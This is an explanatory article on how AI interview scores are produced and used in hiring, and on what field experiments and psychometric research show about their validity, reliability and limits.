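# AI interview scores as one input among several in hiring and selection

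## AI interview scores and how selection processes use them

In an AI interview, software asks the questions, scores the answers, or both. The score is the number or grade the software gives an applicant's answers. Employers mostly use these interviews between the written application and the first conversation with a person, and some fellowship programmes now select participants the same way. Sellers and users of the software commonly describe the score as one input to a decision that people make.

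The phrase "one input among several" covers very different arrangements. One recruiter might read every transcript and treat the score as a second opinion, while another sorts two thousand applicants by score and opens only the top thirty files. A person makes the decision in both cases, but the second recruiter rejects 1,970 applicants based on their scores alone.

### One applicant's route to an offer

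Bijo Thomas applied to Experis, a recruitment brand, for a job as a senior AI solutions architect. He expected a human interviewer but met an avatar named Sophie, which smiled and asked follow-up questions. He passed that interview, had two more rounds with human interviewers and got the job, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process*, which drew on Business Insider's reporting.

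Thomas saw three interviews, but the employer's side of such a process has more steps. His application would normally go into an applicant tracking system, the database in which a recruiting team records where each candidate stands. Someone also has to decide what the AI interview will ask. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes a typical current product from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, in which AI agents hold structured voice interviews, run skills assessments and score the candidates. According to AWS, the software proposes the questions and the competencies (clusters of skills and knowledge that a job needs), and recruiting managers can change both before the interviews start.

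After the interview, the recruiter gets a report. Amazon's report contains assessment scores, a transcript and an AI-written summary, but not the applicant's name, according to a USA TODAY article by Greta Reich republished by Money Talks News. Talview's report lists strengths, areas for improvement and a score for each competency, according to the vendor's help page *How to Interpret Competency Scores in Interview Insights*. In June 2026, the video-interview company HireVue introduced a voice interviewer that gives recruiters a ranked set of candidates, according to Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience*.

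The recruiter uses these reports to draw up a shortlist for human interviews. Some employers set a cut-off score, and applicants who score below it do not reach the next stage. Even without an official cut-off, a recruiter with time for ten interviews may create one in practice by taking only the top ten from a ranked list. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company that sells AI interviews, urges employers to have a recruiter review the scores before advancing or declining anyone, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). An offer follows the human interviews, but most applicants do not get that far. Among job seekers who had completed an AI interview, 28% moved to the next round, 13% got a formal rejection and 51% never heard back, according to Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026).

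### How an answer becomes a number

Talkpush, a recruiting software vendor, describes how its own system scores interviews. A voice or web agent interviews the candidate, and the conversation is transcribed. A large language model then assesses the whole transcript using a separate rubric for each skill the role needs, giving each skill a grade from 0 to 5 and a short paragraph of analysis. The system combines the grades into an overall score, and the recruiter can see all of this, including the rubrics.

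A rubric is a written scoring standard. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), a paper on an experimental interviewing system, defines one as a set of dimensions, such as autonomy or programming ability, each with ordered levels and a written description (an "anchor") for every level. A rubric with six dimensions and four levels needs 24 anchors, and the quality of the score depends heavily on how well they are written.

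Some scoring anchors describe how a person performs at work over weeks or months, but a model grading an interview has only the applicant's answers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025), which compares the grades that language models give to confident and hedged answers, uses a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 means that the applicant shows the competency consistently in familiar procedures and needs a supervisor's guidance for new skills. A 2 means that the applicant shows it inconsistently, even after repeated instruction. To assign either grade, the model has to infer how applicants work from how they talk about work, as human interviewers also do.

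The overall score loses information in the separate grades. With equal weights, an applicant with grades of 5, 3 and 1 gets a 3, and so does an applicant with three 3s. If the 1 is for the job's main skill, the recruiter needs to look at the separate grades.

Systems differ in when they grade and how they divide the work. In *Beyond the Resumé*, a language model revises its grade during the interview. One applicant's résumé claimed that a fraud-detection model had gone into use, but the applicant then explained that a compliance restructuring had prevented it. The language model withdrew that evidence and shifted its estimate only slightly from high towards medium, because plenty of other evidence remained. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) covers a format in which applicants go through a series of short interviews. One agent prepares the transcript, and then a separate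 agent scores each criterion. The paper reports reliability on a par with human experts but notes a mismatch, since its system scores only text.

In older systems, the applicant recorded answers to fixed questions alone, and software measured features of the words, the pitch and cadence of the voice, and in some systems head position and facial movement. A statistical model trained on answers that human raters had already scored then used these features to predict the rating a human would give. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes HireVue models that scored fifteen competencies from the words alone. Earlier studies had found larger differences between demographic groups when models included nonverbal behaviour, and applicants may object to a machine evaluating their faces.

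For an auditor, the main difference is the source of the scoring standard. The older design takes it from human ratings, so the model copies any errors the raters made, while the newer design uses a rubric that anyone with access can read and dispute. That is an improvement, but neither a readable rubric nor a fluent written explanation of the grade proves that the model applied the rubric. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* lists lack of explainability among its limitations and proposes that future versions justify each grade with direct quotations from the applicant.

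### Collecting, scoring and deciding

A human interviewer collects information from the applicant, scores it, and decides what happens next. Software can take over any of these jobs without the others. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human or an AI interviewer and left the scoring and the decision to human recruiters in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, according to Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours* (2026). Because the experiment did not use AI scores, this result is evidence only about using AI to ask the questions.

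Deciding is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, Liu, Eaton and colleagues surveyed 233 organisations in 2023 and asked those with at least one AI hiring tool how they used it. About 46% never used AI for scoring and ranking, and 32% never used it in "enacting decisions". But the second category included chatbots and automatic messages to applicants, so an employer whose software only sent out rejections could count as a user. The figures therefore don't show that employers trusted software more with decisions than with scores.

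### Validity, reliability and AUC

Validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, usually given as a correlation from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Across five organisations, Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of .24 between HireVue's scores and measures of job performance. If both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen employees is the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers did not correct the correlation for the factors that usually make such figures too low, so the true relation may be stronger. Four of the paper's five authors work at HireVue.

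The same paper reports a correlation of .66 between the scores and human ratings of the interviews. This correlation is much higher but less useful to an employer, who wants to know who will do the job well rather than how a trained rater would grade the interview.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when the thing it measures has not changed. If an applicant gives equally good answers on Monday and Thursday but gets a 4 the first time and a 2 the second, the score is unreliable. Liff and colleagues report a correlation of .72 between scores from repeated interviews. Reliability limits validity because an inconsistent score cannot correlate strongly with any other measure.

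AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an employer hires ten people, of whom five succeed and five fail. There are 25 ways to pair a success with a failure. If the success had the higher score in 16 of those pairs, the AUC is 16/25, or .64. An AUC of .5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every success scored higher than every failure.

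### How common AI interviews are

The highest recent figure for employers comes from Greenhouse, a company with a product to sell. It polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries for a report published in November 2026, and 52% said their organisations already used structured AI interviews. Including those who planned to start within a year, the share was 73%. In the UK and Ireland, 41% used them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*.

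Other surveys found lower numbers. A December 2025 survey by SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, found that 27% used AI in recruiting for any purpose, with résumé parsing and interview scheduling among the common uses. (The report gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey of hiring managers in which 23% reported using AI in pre-screening interviews. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers by university researchers, describes AI use in hiring as modest, and lowest in collecting and assessing information, the phase that includes interviews.

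Part of the gap may be real growth over 2026, and part is surely due to differences in who responded. In SHRM's sample, 60% of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of small ones. Adoption of AI interviewers has been strongest in frontline, campus and early-career hiring, according to SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*. Most likely, AI interviews are now common at large employers and for jobs with many applicants, but most employers still don't use them.

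Applicants' own reports are a poor guide to how many employers use AI interviews, because each applicant may have applied to dozens of employers. *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 63% of US job seekers in another Greenhouse survey, in April 2026, said they had been through an AI interview. If only one employer in twenty used them, an applicant who reached the interview stage with twenty employers would still have a 64% chance of having at least one AI interview.

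Employers adopt AI interviews mainly because they receive so many applications. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency platform, gets about 1.5 million a year. It began using an AI interviewer for roles below director level and has since hired more than 240 people whom the AI screened first. Goldman Sachs had 360,000 applicants for 2,600 internships in 2025. According to LinkedIn's research, the number of US candidates per open role has doubled in four years.

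Applicants' use of AI makes the problem worse, because a polished application now reveals less about its author. Black Enterprise's *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (2026) reports that 77% of US job seekers in another Greenhouse survey had used AI in their search. According to McKelvey Connect's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025), 72% of respondents to a survey by TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, thought AI-generated résumés were easy to spot. That confidence is hard to reconcile with Greenhouse's employer poll, in which 90% of respondents believed they had turned away real candidates over suspected fake or AI-generated applications.

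Greenhouse argues for AI interviews on the grounds that most applicants would never have talked to a person anyway. By its count, 97% of applications never reach a conversation. That figure comes from a vendor, but the point is fair, because for many applicants the alternative to an AI interview is a quick look at their résumé or no review at all.

### Whether the score is one input, and whether that makes it safe

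The vendor AWS promises recruiters control of final hiring decisions, and Dina Taylor of HireVue, another vendor, told Reich that a human recruiter always makes the final decision. Kathleen Creel of the University of Michigan, co-author of a study of AI-based candidate screening, doubts that many recruiters look at low-scoring applicants, and she sees human involvement as partly a legal defence. In a Greenhouse report that Reich cites, only 21% of recruiters and hiring managers were very confident that their systems were not filtering out qualified people.

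A recruiter can misuse a score by trusting it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a recruiter might reject an applicant who scored 2 although the transcript contains an excellent answer. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, as when a recruiter ignores scores that have predicted performance well and goes by a feeling about the candidate. Agreeing with a score does not prove automation bias, because the recruiter may have read the transcript before rejecting the applicant, and the hiring record will look the same either way.

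Employers can try to keep the AI interview score as one input among several, and safe to use, by limiting the AI to skill checks and having people judge everything else later. Each check assesses one defined, job-relevant skill against a stated standard. Johnny Campbell, who runs a training company for recruiters, told SHRM that the organisations with the most success start from narrowly defined uses. This approach assumes that the later human judgement is good and that nobody treats a grade for spoken Spanish as a grade for the whole person.

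The opposing view is that the score should carry more weight because human judgment makes selection worse. Human interviewers score inconsistently, so overriding the score's recommendation may replace a weak predictor with a weaker one. Discretion that an employer added as a safeguard would then lower the quality of its hires. But this argument requires a score that has been shown to be valid for the job in question, and research does not yet support automating the whole decision. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that established that automated systems can safely make final employment decisions.

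A third option is for employers not to use AI to score interviews. Software might still ask questions, take notes or produce transcripts, but people would do all of the scoring. One reason to choose this option is that AI can make biased decisions look objective and therefore harder to question, as Emilio Castilla of MIT warns. Nicole Csizar of BambooHR, a human-resources software company, wants AI to help interviewers, not replace them. However, *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 67% of the HR professionals in BambooHR's own survey would trust AI to conduct an interview alone. This third option also takes up recruiters' time, and Coinbase would need a great deal of it to handle its 1.5 million applications a year.

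## Choosing what the AI asks and what it scores

An employer can use an AI interviewer only to ask the questions or also to grade the answers. The evidence for using AI to ask questions is much stronger than the evidence for using it to judge an applicant's overall suitability for the job.

### The case for narrow skill checks

One argument for limiting the AI to skill checks is that people can write a standard for a defined skill. The CEFR, a European scale of language ability, has six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient), and a call centre can ask for one of them. Overall suitability has no such scale, and two managers with the same vacancy may want different people without either being wrong. Zhao and Wei make the related complaint that a single "AI match score" can mix up whether applicants meet the stated requirements with whether they are likely to reply to a recruiter. They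 think this makes systems harder to compare and easier to oversell.

Once there is a standard, an expert can check the AI's grade against it. A Spanish teacher can listen to ten minutes of an applicant's Spanish and say whether the AI placed it at the right level. A senior developer can do the same for an answer about JavaScript. For overall suitability, the nearest thing to an expert is an experienced interviewer, but the employer has reason to doubt interviewers' judgement.

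Checking also reveals errors. If the AI fails a fluent Spanish speaker, an auditor can hear the mistake in the recording, and can estimate how often this happens by sampling fifty rejected applicants. A wrong judgement about suitability shows only in the applicant's later work. Rejected applicants never do that work for this employer, so it can't count the good ones it turned away, though it can count its bad hires.

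An interview grade can be correct and still be useless. A call centre could grade applicants' English grammar perfectly and learn very little about which of them stay calm with an angry customer. The employer needs separate evidence that the skill matters for the job. It also needs to define the skill specifically enough to check. An expert can easily check whether an applicant can write a working web form, but will have more trouble checking for "mid-level JavaScript", and can hardly check "communication" at all until someone says what good communication looks like in that job.

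### What narrow checks leave out

Employers also care about things that no skill check covers. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that recruiters for customer-service jobs in the Philippines assess interviews for experience, spoken English, salary expectations and the risk that the applicant will soon leave. Of these, only spoken English is a skill with a published standard. An applicant with perfect English can still quit after a week, and turnover is one of the industry's main problems. By some US estimates, up to 60% of call-centre workers leave each year.

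Job knowledge tests are narrow, but they predict performance almost as well as structured interviews, which ask everyone the same job-related questions and grade the answers on a fixed scale. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the average correlation with job performance is .40 for job knowledge tests and .42 for structured interviews. But a correlation of .40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in performance, which leaves a lot that other assessments could help predict.

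Whether human interviewers pick up what the AI leaves out depends on how they interview. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of unstructured interviews, where interviewers ask what they like and form an impression, at .19. An employer that limits the AI to skill checks and leaves everything else to a friendly chat therefore gets a good measure of those skills but a poor measure of the rest, which is the larger part. Anyone who favours narrow AI checks also needs to improve the human interview.

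Structured interviews take time, so employers have mostly kept them for a few finalists, as Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. An AI interviewer could give one to every applicant. This is probably the best reason to go beyond narrow checks, but it only supports letting the AI ask broad questions, since people could still grade the answers.

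### The AI asks and people score

Jabarian and Henkel ran their experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. PSG received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and gave the other 13,396 a choice between the two.

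Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview on a three-point scale and decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian confirmed in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that applicants in the AI group didn't speak to a person before that decision.

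Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the AI group and 8.70% of the human group, a 12% increase that amounts to about one extra offer for every hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures cover everyone assigned to each group, so part of the gain comes from the extra offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month after starting.

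The detailed figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The September 2026 revision, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), reports the same 12% increase in offers and also no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

One possible explanation is that recruiters were more lenient with applicants they hadn't met. They gave the AI group higher interview scores, mostly by rating fewer applicants low and more medium. But if leniency were the only cause, the extra hires should have had worse retention and productivity, and they didn't. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information because its interviews were more consistent while still responding to the individual applicant. This is plausible, though coverage differed little in the 2025 version, where 42% of AI interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of human ones.

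Recruiters also put less weight on the interview score and more on the language test when AI had conducted the interview. They may have distrusted AI interviews, or they may have discounted any interview they hadn't conducted themselves. The experiment doesn't show which, because recruiters scored their own interviews in the human group but had taken no part in the ones they scored in the AI group. The firm could test this by having some recruiters score interviews that other recruiters conducted. Either way, an employer that changes who asks the questions may also unintentionally change how much the interview counts.

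When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. They had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a human, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable when an employer offers a choice. In a survey after the interview, 3.30% of respondents in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it.

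The researchers have ties to PSG, which supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, according to the paper. On 1 August 2025, after the study had ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's Chief AI Economist and renewed a five-year research partnership with it. The preregistration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), gives some protection against picking favourable outcomes afterwards. The researchers registered the trial on 6 March 2025, before the first applications, and uploaded an analysis plan the next day. They added a corrected plan on 25 March, when the experiment was already running.

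The results may not carry over to other jobs. A phone interview for a call centre is partly a sample of the work. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. The gain also depends on the human interviewers the AI replaces, so an employer whose recruiters already follow their interview guide closely would gain less.

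### The AI also scores

Aka and colleagues studied an AI that interviews applicants and grades their skills. It belongs to micro1, an online recruitment platform, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then grades each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter gets a report with these grades, an overall score from 0 to 100 and a proctoring score to flag possible cheating.

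In the first of two experiments, the platform advertised four technical jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the 1,108 people who completed it into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each applicant's résumé and a keyword-based score of how well it matched the job, while recruiters for the other also saw the AI report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists, without seeing the AI report or knowing which group an applicant came from. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

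Everyone in this comparison had completed the AI interview, so the gap can't be due to more motivated applicants being more likely to finish it. Part of the gap could be due to the recruiters, because each worked in only one condition. If those who got the report happened to be better at their job, randomly assigning the applicants would not correct for that.

The second experiment added the AI interview to a normal hiring process for a junior front-end engineer, a programmer who builds the part of a website that users see. Of 34,493 applicants, 25,536 entered a process with an AI interview and 8,957 entered one without. Only about a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters shortlisted 35 applicants from each group. The hiring manager's interview was passed by 19 of those from the AI interview group and 12 from the other group, a difference of 20 percentage points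 but only seven people.

Aka and colleagues shuffled the group labels among the finalists 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. About 15% of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the real one (permutation p = 0.149), while researchers usually look for less than 5%. The table shows the unadjusted results of both experiments, with finalists who missed the last interview either counted as failures or left out.

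| Jobs and treatment of no-shows | Passed, with AI report | Passed, without | Difference in points | Permutation p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four technical jobs, no-shows fail | 46% | 29% | 17.5 | 0.034 |
| Four technical jobs, no-shows left out | 58% | 38% | 20.4 | 0.034 |
| Junior front-end engineer, no-shows fail | 54% | 34% | 20.0 | 0.149 |
| Junior front-end engineer, no-shows left out | 61% | 36% | 24.9 | 0.083 |

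All four differences are in the same direction, and they grow after adjusting for résumé scores and other characteristics. For the front-end job, the p-value falls to 0.031 after adjustment when no-shows are counted as failures. But with only 70 finalists, a result that becomes clear only after adjustment is fairly weak evidence. Even the stronger experiment is imprecise. Its standard error is 8.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

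The group sizes in the front-end experiment also don't match the reported random assignment, which was 70/30 in favour of the AI process. The groups had 25,536 and 8,957 applicants, a 74/26 split, and a difference this large would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size. Aka and colleagues dropped everyone who had applied more than once, which may partly explain the mismatch. They say that keeping one application per person instead doesn't meaningfully change the estimates, and the groups looked alike on nearly every measured characteristic, but an auditor should still ask what caused the mismatch.

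In the four-job experiment, recruiters with the report chose finalists whose résumé scores were about 5.5 points lower on average, but 48% of these finalists had at least a Mid-level grade in every skill, compared with 23% of the other finalists. Résumé scores did little to distinguish the top applicants, whose scores clustered just below the maximum. The AI interview also exposed claims that applicants couldn't back up. In the front-end experiment, the job required the web technologies React, JavaScript and CSS. About 21% of those who completed the interview listed at least one of these on their résumé but were graded Not Familiar with it.

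The finding that those applicants overstated their skills depends on the AI having graded them correctly, so the researchers hired an independent senior developer to check. The developer read 60 interview transcripts without seeing the AI's grades and judged whether each applicant had shown any ability in each of three skills. The developer and the AI agreed on 96.1% of the 180 judgements. In all seven disagreements, the AI passed the applicant on a skill and the developer did not, so in this sample the AI never failed an applicant whom the developer would have passed.

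This example supports using narrow skill checks, because it had a clear question, a qualified expert and countable errors. But the developer answered only a yes-or-no question, so the check doesn't cover the line between Junior and Mid-level. The platform's own pass mark for the front-end job required Mid-level in all three skills. An employer that wants to use the finer grades would have to ask an expert to assign them too.

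Aka and colleagues also examined where the report helps most, using data on 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles. They trained one statistical model to predict who would pass the hiring manager's interview from conventional information such as the résumé score, and a second that also used the AI's skill grades. Adding the grades raised the AUC from .62 to .79 for junior roles and from .78 to .86 for all other roles. The larger gain for junior roles makes sense because new graduates have less to put on a résumé than experienced applicants do. However, the sample contains only people whom recruiters had already advanced, and some hiring managers may have heard about the AI's results. Both field experiments covered junior technical jobs, so Aka and colleagues treat the effects found there as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve.

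Neither experiment shows that the AI should do the grading. Recruiters without the report had no interview to use, so the experiments compared an AI-graded interview with a résumé. If people had graded the same interviews, their shortlists might have been just as good or better. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had both professional recruiters and an AI assess the same applicants' interviews, a design that suits this question. An employer can copy it on a small scale by having recruiters grade a sample of AI interviews before they see the software's grades.

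### Scores and job performance

Aka and colleagues measured whether applicants passed another interview, but did not follow them into the job. Passing an interview is a weaker outcome than it may seem, because two interviews can reward the same irrelevant quality. If both the AI and the hiring manager like confident speakers, the AI's grades will predict the manager's decision even in a job where confidence doesn't help. Jabarian and Henkel followed people into work, but their AI gave no scores, so neither experiment tests whether an AI interview score predicts job performance.

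Liff and colleagues found an average correlation of .24 between HireVue's scores and job performance. That result comes from the older kind of system, which learned to imitate human ratings. It may not apply to a language model with a rubric, which might do better or worse. Vendors may instead cite an improvement on their own historical data, but Zhao and Wei caution that such a gain does not prove better hiring or job performance.

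An employer with enough hires can check for itself how well AI interview scores predict job performance. It would record the scores, hide them from recruiters and managers, and compare them with performance ratings six months or a year later. If the true correlation is .24, the employer needs about 135 hires for an 80% chance of detecting it. Coinbase has made more than 240 hires from its AI-screened applicants, which is enough. But if low scorers were rejected, the data would cover only the upper part of the score range, and the correlation would look weaker than it is.

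Most employers don't hire 135 people for the same kind of job in a year, which gives them a practical reason to use narrow checks. A small company can afford to pay a developer to review 60 transcripts, but it can't afford a validity study. The developer can't tell the company whether the skill matters, but that is often obvious, as it is with JavaScript for a front-end engineer.

### How scores fail

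In July 2021, journalists Hilke Schellmann and Sheridan Wall tested two AI interview products, Curious Thing and MyInterview, for MIT Technology Review. Schellmann answered the questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for her English, and MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job. MyInterview had transcribed her German as unrelated English words.

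Both tests predate current language models, and a model that grades a transcript against a rubric would very probably detect that the answers were in German or made no sense. The result is therefore poor evidence about the products on sale in 2026. But it suggests a simple way to test any of them, by submitting answers that contain no evidence and checking whether the software still scores them. Five minutes of fluent talk that doesn't answer the question would be a more realistic test than a reading from Wikipedia.

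Ideally, the software would decline to grade such an interview and pass it to a person. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tests rules for this, which require enough evidence and a stable result before an automated decision. One family of models wrote the answers used in its experiments and produced most of the reference grades, so agreement between the system and those grades is weak evidence that either is right. Vendors' own tests can have the same flaw, so an auditor should ask who wrote the sample answers and who graded them.

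A more ordinary problem is that an applicant's score can change when the interview is repeated. Liff and colleagues found a correlation of .72 between repeated interviews. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve and an employer advances the top half of applicants, about one applicant in four would get a different result the second time. Some of this variation comes from the applicants, who have good and bad days. A language model can add to it by giving the same transcript different grades on different runs. An auditor can isolate the model's variation by submitting each transcript ten times. If the grades change, the employer can average several runs, or have a person grade the applicants whose grades fall on both sides of the cut-off.

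The transcript may contain errors, and when a language model grades only the text, they count as the applicant's errors. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved much since then, but a lower average error rate doesn't mean that the gap has closed. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment provides little evidence on this, because although they list accents among the challenges for voice agents, they describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one. Even so, 7% of the AI interviews had technical difficulties.

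An expert who reads the same faulty transcript as the AI may well agree with its grade. The developer in Aka and colleagues' study worked from transcripts, so the 96.1% agreement can't rule out transcription errors. Employers should have their experts listen to at least some of the recordings and include applicants with a range of accents in the sample.

Scoring qualities such as warmth or enthusiasm calls for care because the AI may miss tone of voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) finds that current voice systems often behave as if they had only a transcript, and that instructions to pay attention to vocal delivery helped only partly and inconsistently. The work concerns voice AI in general, not job interviews, but a "warmth" score from such a system might reflect friendly wording rather than a warm voice.

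Applicants can also get help from AI during the interview. A second device can listen to the question and show an answer for the applicant to read out. Employers that adopted AI interviews because AI-written applications had become uninformative now face the same problem in the interview. Such help also weakens the case for narrow skill checks, because the questions that are easiest to grade have clear right answers, which a language model can supply in seconds. An expert who reviews the transcript can confirm that an answer about React is correct, but not that the applicant knew it.

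Micro1's proctoring score is one defence, and applicants in the front-end experiment needed at least 70% on it to pass. Follow-up questions about the applicant's own work may also help, because an assistant that doesn't know what the applicant did has to make something up. A later supervised test is stronger protection. In Aka and colleagues' four-job experiment, the hiring manager passed only about 54% of the finalists the AI had graded as skilled. Some of the others may have had help with the AI interview, and some may have failed for reasons unrelated to their technical skills. An employer could check for such help by repeating two or three of the AI's questions in the human interview and comparing the answers.

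## Choosing where the score enters the process

An employer can use an AI interview score in four ways. It can set a cut-off, or it can sort applicants by score and have recruiters start with the highest scorers. It can show the score in each applicant's file, next to the résumé, and let recruiters decide how much weight to give it. Or it can give the score a fixed weight in a final total that also includes human ratings.

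The same software can serve any of these arrangements. The company pymetrics, which assessed job applicants through online games, scored each applicant from 0 to 1 for the job, and a score below 0.5 normally meant "do not recommend". But some of its clients saw the scores as red, yellow and green labels, and others saw them as five tiers (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*).

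Employers can also move from one arrangement to another without noticing. When a recruiter sorts applicants by a score in their files, the score becomes a ranking. If the recruiter then runs out of time before reaching the end of the list, the ranking acts as a cut-off. A weighted total requires a human rating for every applicant it covers. Few employers have the staff to rate thousands of people, so most would need a cut-off first to decide whom to rate.

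### The cut-off

A cut-off makes the interview score the only input for everyone below it, even if the employer has their résumés and test results on file.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs. Human interviewers meet the 100 applicants with the highest AI interview scores, choose ten and reject 90. The employer can truthfully say that people chose everyone it hired, but it rejected the other 900 applicants, 91% of all those rejected, on the score alone.

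A cut-off loses fewer good applicants when the score is more valid. Suppose the score and true quality correlate at .4 and both follow a bell curve. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, a cut-off at the top tenth then keeps about 27 of the 100 best, and a cut-off at the top half keeps about 77. A correlation of .4 is fairly generous, since Liff and colleagues found .24 for HireVue's older scores. At .24, the two cut-offs would keep about 19 and 67.

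A lenient cut-off takes more of recruiters' time. The table continues the illustration with a correlation of .4 and either an hour for each human interview, including notes, or ten minutes for reading a transcript.

| Cut-off | Applicants admitted | Of the 100 best, kept | Hours to interview them all | Hours to read all their transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top tenth | 100 | 27 | 100 | 17 |
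| Top fifth | 200 | 44 | 200 | 33 |
| Top half | 500 | 77 | 500 | 83 |
| Top four fifths | 800 | 95 | 800 | 133 |

Moving the cut-off from the top tenth to the top half keeps 50 more of the best applicants. If the employer interviews everyone above the cut-off, that takes eight extra hours of interviews for each of the 50. If recruiters read the transcripts first, it takes 80 extra minutes of reading for each, and the employer can still limit the interviews to 100 people.

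But the employer only wants ten people, and a lenient cut-off also admits many weaker applicants. Under the strict cut-off, 27% of those admitted are among the best, compared with 15% under the lenient one. If recruiters then chose at random, the strict cut-off would give better hires. A lenient cut-off improves hiring only if recruiters can tell good applicants from poor ones at the next stage, or if they still use the score there.

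An employer that lacks the resources for a lenient cut-off can still consider some low scorers through a second route. In the illustration, 73 of the best 100 applicants fall below the strict cut-off, most of them not far below it. About one in eight of the next 400 applicants by score is among the best 100, compared with one in 22 of the bottom 500. Recruiters should therefore look first at applicants just below the cut-off, and at low scorers with other strong evidence, such as a good work sample.

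It also makes sense for recruiters to review candidates whose scores are uncertain. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that gives recruiters a second list, made up of candidates whose ranking is especially uncertain, and lets them choose how many to see. Employers can also let rejected applicants ask for a human review. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. Applicants may react better even if reviewers don't find good candidates the AI rejected, so employers need to count how often reviewers change the result.

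Recruiters should also read a random sample of transcripts from below the cut-off to estimate how many good applicants the employer is losing. The sample is a poor way to find those applicants, because fifty transcripts take about eight hours to read and would include only about four of the best applicants in the illustration.

These losses need to be compared with those of the résumé filter that the AI interview often replaces. According to Entrepreneur, the software company Zapier told Business Insider that AI interviews let it screen up to five times more applicants than before. If the résumé filter was stricter or less valid, an AI interview with a cut-off may be an improvement, even though it still excludes people on the score alone.

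### Ranking and reading order

Ranking candidates doesn't reject anyone by itself, but recruiters give far more attention to those at the top of the list. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Singh and Joachims argued in 2018 that fairness checks on rankings should therefore measure who gets attention as well as who gets selected.

High-ranked applicants might get more interviews because they are better or because they appear higher on the list. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) separates these two explanations in an online marketplace where customers choose among professionals. The company randomly swapped the positions of some search results and counted how often customers contacted each professional. Position had a large effect, but a much smaller one than the company had estimated from data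 without random swaps. Between the 11th and 19th places, position made little difference.

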